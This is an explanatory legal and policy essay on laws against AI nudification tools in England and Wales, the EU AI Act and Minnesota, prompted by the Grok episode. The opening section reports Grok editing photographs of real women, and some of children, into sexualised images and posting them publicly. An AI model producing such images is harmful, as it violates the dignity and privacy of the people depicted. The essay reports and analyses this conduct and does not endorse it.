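In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to edit the pictures to show the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok often did so and posted the result under the original picture, where the woman and her followers could see it. Some of the pictures showed children. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation in replies so that only paying subscribers could use it. Five days later, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

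The most widely quoted estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI software, it classified about 65% of the sample as sexualised and applied that share to the total. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children.

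The figure covers more than fake nudes, because the researchers' definition of sexualised included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, or in a sexual pose or situation. They didn't examine the requests behind the pictures, so some may show invented people or users who had asked for edits of themselves. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both estimates show how quickly a tool inside a large social network can produce such pictures, but neither measures how many women were victims.

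Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Biometric Update, 61 privacy authorities warned in a joint statement that image generators built into social media had enabled non-consensual intimate imagery.

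Ofcom's investigation exposed a gap in British law. The regulator could examine how X dealt with illegal images on its network, but said it could not investigate the creation of such images on Grok's standalone service because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. A law on the tools themselves would apply whether or not anyone posted the images.

### How the episode changed legislation

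The scandal mostly sped up existing British plans. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok pictures spread, ministers had promised to ban nudification tools. In January they said they would quickly bring the offence of creating sexual deepfakes into force and ban the tools through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

The effect was greater in Brussels. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, contained no ban on nudification tools. By April 2026, both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to add one (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). Negotiators agreed on the final text on 7 May.

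Minnesota's legislators had been considering a ban since 2025, so the Grok pictures cannot have originally prompted it. In court, though, the state has cited the amount of child sexual abuse material it says products like Grok generate.

### Supplying a tool in England and Wales

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images, which are the realistic fakes of adults that the creation offence covers. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so the offence covers both websites that never give users any software and downloadable files containing a trained AI model.

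Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the thing for making such images. The circumstances could include its advertisements, sample pictures and the choices it offers. If a site invites users to undress people in uploaded photographs, a line in its terms forbidding misuse is unlikely to protect the supplier. Because prosecutors do not have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to make the images, suppliers are easier to convict under this test than under the UK's offence of supplying articles for fraud, which depends on what the supplier knew or intended.

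Consent matters only as part of a defence. The offence covers tools for making purported intimate images of anyone, including people who have agreed to them. A supplier can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. A company that makes sexual images for adult performers might have this defence if it checks the identity and agreement of each person shown. A checkbox asking users to confirm they have permission would probably not be enough, because the user is the person most likely to lie.

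The maker of a general image generator is harder to prosecute because it supplies the tool for many uses, and a reasonable person would not usually regard making intimate images as one of them. That could change if the company advertised a mode for sexual content or kept the service unchanged after learning that many users were undressing real people. The word "adapts" also covers someone who retrains a general model to produce nudes, even if the original developer has committed no offence.

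The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for creating or requesting a sexual deepfake. A supplier sentenced to at least 12 months may also have to register with the police as a sex offender. When a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. This personal liability could matter more than a fine on a small company, which its owners can close and replace. British citizens and companies can also commit the offence abroad, but a foreign operator with no British staff is much harder to bring before a court.

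Section 66K protects internet companies that only carry or briefly store other people's data. A company that hosts a tool for someone else is also protected if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly once it finds out. The definition of an internet service provider is broad enough to include app stores. Other defences cover the police, the intelligence services and people helping Ofcom with online safety. Academic researchers are not listed, so someone who builds a generator to test detection software would have to rely on the reasonable-person test or prove that they took all reasonable steps.

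The Home Office published non-statutory guidance for the police on 15 October, more than three months after the offence took effect. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) covers sections 66I to 66L and is for chief officers in ordinary forces and in those that police the railways, defence sites and civil nuclear sites.

The same Act has a separate offence for tools that make sexual images of children, which also covers possession and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Section 66I does not punish mere possession of an adult nudification tool. This difference is easier to justify than the one between real and fake threats in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because children cannot consent to sexual images as adults can, so a tool made to produce such images of children has no lawful use.

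### What the AI Act prohibits

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the European Union's ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden AI practices. Point (ba) prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel point covers child sexual abuse material.

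A further paragraph limits point (ba), which on its own might seem to ban any image generator that someone could misuse. Under that paragraph, a provider (the company or person that offers the system) breaks the ban in only two cases.

In the first case, the system's intended purpose is to make such material. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second case does not cover a single accidental nude, which is not reproducible, or a system that a few experts can misuse only after extensive retraining, which is a significant modification.

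Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, lists possible safeguards. Providers can remove sexual material from their training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, or detect abusive users. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the forbidden output. The standard will therefore rise as filters improve, and a system that complied in 2026 might not comply two years later. Providers must also respond when people report misuse.

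The ban is narrower for users ("deployers"), who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who edits holiday pictures with a poorly protected tool does not break the ban if the tool accidentally produces a nude, but someone who gets round a lawful system's safeguards to make one does.

However, as with the AI Act's labelling duty, a person who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. The man in the first example case, who makes a fake nude of his colleague at home, therefore does not break the act, though the company whose tool he uses probably does. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law.

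### Realism and the limits on expression

The EU's realism requirement concerns how the person looks or sounds, not whether viewers believe the scene. Recital 12 describes material that shows someone's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is absurd or the body does not match their own. A realistic nude of a colleague on the moon would count. The labelled nude in the second example case would also count, because the caption does not change her appearance. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.

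The list of intimate parts covers the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Several kinds of nudity remain lawful for AI tools:

- pictures that show nobody identifiable
- realistic partial nudity that reveals no intimate part and shows no sexual act
- artistic nudes that do not depict an identifiable person realistically
- medical images and virtual fitting rooms, if the person has consented or no intimate part is visible

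A tool may also edit an existing nude if the edit does not expose more of the body or change a sexual act. Brightening the picture or replacing the background is allowed. Doctors may use AI images of a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

In Recital 14, the European Union defends these rules as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It relies on the rights to dignity, bodily and mental integrity, private life, data protection and equality, among others. It also argues that the ban is closely tailored, because it applies only when the depiction is realistic, the person is identifiable, the nudity or explicitness has been added, and the material was made without consent. Providers of general tools need to take only reasonable and adequate measures.

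These are good reasons, and a European court will probably accept most of them. But they support a ban on abuse of private people more strongly than a ban on political art. The ban has no exception for satire or matters of public concern, unlike Denmark's proposed likeness right and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offence for images of adults.

In the fourth example case, an artist who uses AI to draw a cartoon nude of a head of government is safe because the body is not realistic. The ban on use does apply to a professional artist who makes a photorealistic version with AI, whatever its political point, but not to a private individual who makes the same image at home for his own gratification. A court could interpret the rule in light of the right to free expression, but the rule's wording gives the artist little help.

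The realistic bikini picture in the third case is outside the EU ban as long as the bikini covers the intimate parts, and English law usually leads to the same result. Many of the Grok pictures behind the 3 million estimate were of this kind, so the ban leaves out much of the material from the episode that persuaded European legislators to act. This limit is defensible because a ban on every unwanted bikini picture would be hard to distinguish from a ban on embarrassing people, but it leaves many of the women who complained in January with no claim under this rule.

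### General-purpose and open-weight models

Grok in early January 2026 would have been a good test of the rule for providers. The output was foreseeable and reproducible, since users repeatedly obtained it with ordinary requests, and the safeguards failed. A regulator would still have to separate pictures that exposed intimate parts from those that showed swimwear. xAI says its image tool now has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them.

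Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. A developer can make the model refuse some requests, but cannot monitor how people use their copies or take those copies back. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, who work for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that if someone removes the safeguards and builds a nudification tool, the law should hold that person responsible, not the original developer.

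The final text largely follows this approach. Retraining a model to remove its refusals would usually be a significant technical modification. Recital 12 says that a provider's duty to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as the example. A developer has less protection if the model, as published, makes realistic nudes of real people on request.

Even then, the developer could argue that it has released a model rather than an "AI system". The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when something is added, such as a user interface. On that reading, the person who puts the model behind a website is the provider, and someone who publishes only the weights may not be covered. England's definition of a "thing" avoids this dispute, but prosecutors there would have to show that the developer supplied the weights for making intimate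 images.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU rules to cover misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a named person's portrait or biography. They searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women (about one in six of the female members) and four men whom the sites depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 members appeared on gateway pages. The total of 50 includes people found through search results for pages whose content may never have existed, so it measures exposure to this market more than the number of fakes.

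A website that only links to a nudification tool may not be placing an AI system on the market, so the EU ban might not cover it. The English offence might, if the link amounts to an offer to supply the tool.

### Objections to the European ban

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups, accepts that the harm is real and severe. But it objects that the ban relies on potentially overbroad ideas of intimacy and could affect sex workers, consensual sexual expression, sexual health information and security research. Companies that face large fines may block more than the law requires, because an image generator that refuses every request involving nudity is safer for its owner than one that tries to verify consent.

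The final text partly addresses this concern by permitting consensual material and by not making a company liable merely because someone can defeat its safeguards. But the permission will be of little use to adult performers if no mainstream service will risk offering the tool. Nobody yet has good evidence on how much lawful material the ban will discourage.

The groups also object that legislators used the wrong procedure. The AI Act already has a yearly review in which the Commission can propose new prohibitions, with time for consultation and study. Legislators instead added this ban to a package that was meant to simplify the law and also delayed many safeguards for high-risk AI. In a paper, EDRi and its partners urged members of the Parliament to reject the whole package. AlgorithmWatch signed the paper even though it had called the proposed ban an important step two months earlier.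 Its positions are consistent because it supported the ban but opposed much of the rest of the package.

Since 2025, AlgorithmWatch has also collected reports of nudification tools in app stores and on social networks and passed them to the platforms. The group's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* says that platforms removed some of the tools but often did not respond, and that some apps came back soon afterwards. The campaign group's reports are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often removal works. But they suggest that a ban will achieve little if regulators pursue one app at a time and the same developer can upload another.

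### The first days of the EU ban

Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth site was governed by Estonian law. It attributes the count to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, and its visitor figures match those in Mantzarlis, so the two reports are probably not independent.

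Most of the sites seemed to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm they have consent. Under Recital 12, a system intended for sexual images needs a way to reliably collect the depicted person's consent and to demonstrate it, and a statement by the person uploading the photograph does neither.

Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid violating anyone's privacy. None of the sites refused the picture because of its content. Eight began processing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result.

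The test results do not strictly prove a violation, because the ban protects only identifiable real people. A site could claim that it would have rejected a photograph of a real person, though it's hard to see how it could reliably tell the difference. The article suggests that regulators either obtain full access to the way these services process pictures or create a legal way to test them with real images that people have donated. Either option would help regulators avoid testing a site with a photograph of someone who had not agreed, which would repeat the wrong they were investigating.

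A count on the first morning is weak evidence that the ban has failed, because regulators need time to identify operators, give them a hearing and issue orders. The count does show that the prospect of large fines, public since the summer, had not persuaded the operators of most leading sites to leave the European market. The Green politician Lena Schilling, herself a victim of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

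The fines may also deter small companies less than the maximum suggests. Large companies face a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized companies face whichever is lower. A small operator with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole industry was worth up to $36 million a year, so most of its businesses are presumably small. An order forcing a site off the market would hurt such a business more than the fine.

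The companies that nudification sites depend on are easier to find. The December investigation reported that the sites still used services from mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as a well-known open-weight one. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. It asked under the Digital Services Act because these companies distribute other people's tools.

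National authorities will enforce the ban against most nudification sites. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms, so it would enforce the ban against Grok. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

The Commission also published draft guidelines on 2 December to explain how the bans apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies must comply with the bans in the meantime. The Commission could help them most by stating in the final version what proof of consent is sufficient and when a published model counts as an AI system, though only the EU's courts can give binding answers to such questions.

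### American cases against tool operators

American officials took action against nudification sites before most legislators had written laws for them. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites that had together received more than 200 million visits in six months. He used California's general law against unfair business practices, arguing that the sites helped users break laws on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse images. One company agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. By mid-2025 Chiu's office said that ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. This took almost a year, and a closed site can reopen under another name.

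Victims have sued too. In 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind a tool that a classmate had allegedly used on a picture of her at 14. In January 2026 the commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised Grok pictures of her, arguing among other things that Grok was a defective product. That argument focuses on how the company designed the tool rather than on what any user posted.

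In September 2026, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites that displayed celebrity deepfakes. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reports that users could also make pornography there with real people's faces and bodies. The district attorney declined to say whether he would charge anyone. Seizing a domain name takes a site offline quickly without anyone having to find its owner, but it does not destroy the software.

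### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, which notes that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such a service, which would probably cover the gateway pages that the EU ban may miss. The people depicted can sue for up to three times their losses.

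| | England and Wales | European Union | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 1 August 2026, but a court put it on hold on 2 October |
| Forbidden act | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | Placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it | Letting users nudify a picture, doing it for them or advertising the service |
| General-purpose tools | Covered if a reasonable person would think the supplier provided them for this use | Covered if the output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Covered if users can nudify without technical skill |
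| Consent | Matters only to the defence | Explicit consent takes the material outside the ban | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 for each access, download or use |

Minnesota's law is the simplest of the three and the broadest in several ways. It has no exception for consent, so a service that lets an adult performer alter her own picture would seem to break it. It also has no defence for companies with good safeguards, although a company could argue that it does not "allow" what it tries to block. The definition of an intimate part comes from the state's sexual assault laws and includes the inner thigh, so the law might cover a tool that makes the bikini picture in the third example case. It does not cover the cartoon in the fourth case, because the result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate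 part belongs to the person shown.

That realism requirement could also give operators a defence. The Eighth Circuit held that a labelled parody was not "so realistic" under similar wording in Minnesota's election law. The operator of a nudification tool could label every picture as fake and make the same argument, even though the label would do little to help the woman depicted.

The law exempts services that require real technical or artistic skill from the user. This protects ordinary photo-editing software, and perhaps a model that only an experienced programmer could adapt. A skilled retoucher can cause the same harm, so the exemption also shows that legislators were worried about ease of use.

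xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The US Justice Department supported it, while the ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) shows that the state's best-known civil liberties group had backed the bill. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. But he called the decision to regulate tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology", as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports.

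On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Judges usually grant such an order only if they think the challenger has a fair chance of winning, but the order is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional.

### Whether a nudification tool is speech

xAI argues that Minnesota's law is an overbroad restriction on speech that depends on content. Pictures are a form of expression, and a state can suppress expression by restricting the means of producing it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. An image generator is arguably a modern equivalent, and Minnesota restricts it only when the result shows an intimate part.

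The state's best reply is that it regulates what a product does, like the ban on code that defeats copy protection. The comparison is imperfect because software that unlocks a film works the same way whatever the film shows, while nobody can tell whether a tool has nudified a picture without looking at the result. A court could therefore treat the nudification ban as content-based even if it regards the software as a product.

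Strict scrutiny would then require Minnesota to show that milder measures are not enough. xAI can point to laws against users who publish the images, and to its own lawsuits against users. The state can answer that those measures apply only after the harm is done, that many users are anonymous, and that one tool can serve millions of people. This argument is strong for restricting services built to undress people in images, weaker for restricting a general tool with good filters, and weaker still for restricting consensual images. Adding exceptions for consent and reasonable safeguards, as the EU did, would make the law much easier to defend.

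Section 230, the federal shield for websites that carry other people's content, is a separate obstacle. A tool operator can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the request, and that the software only carried out instructions. But the shield does not cover content that a company helped to create or develop, even in part. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A nudification tool adds the naked body that makes the picture unlawful, so its operator should usually lose this argument.

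App stores, hosting companies and search engines have a better claim to Section 230 protection than the makers of nudification tools, because they distribute a tool or an image that someone else made. The Minnesota law says that it does not alter Section 230, so the state may be unable to enforce the law against them. The AI Challenge Watch summary of xAI's case lists only First Amendment arguments, so the case may end without a ruling on who counts as the creator of an AI-generated nude.
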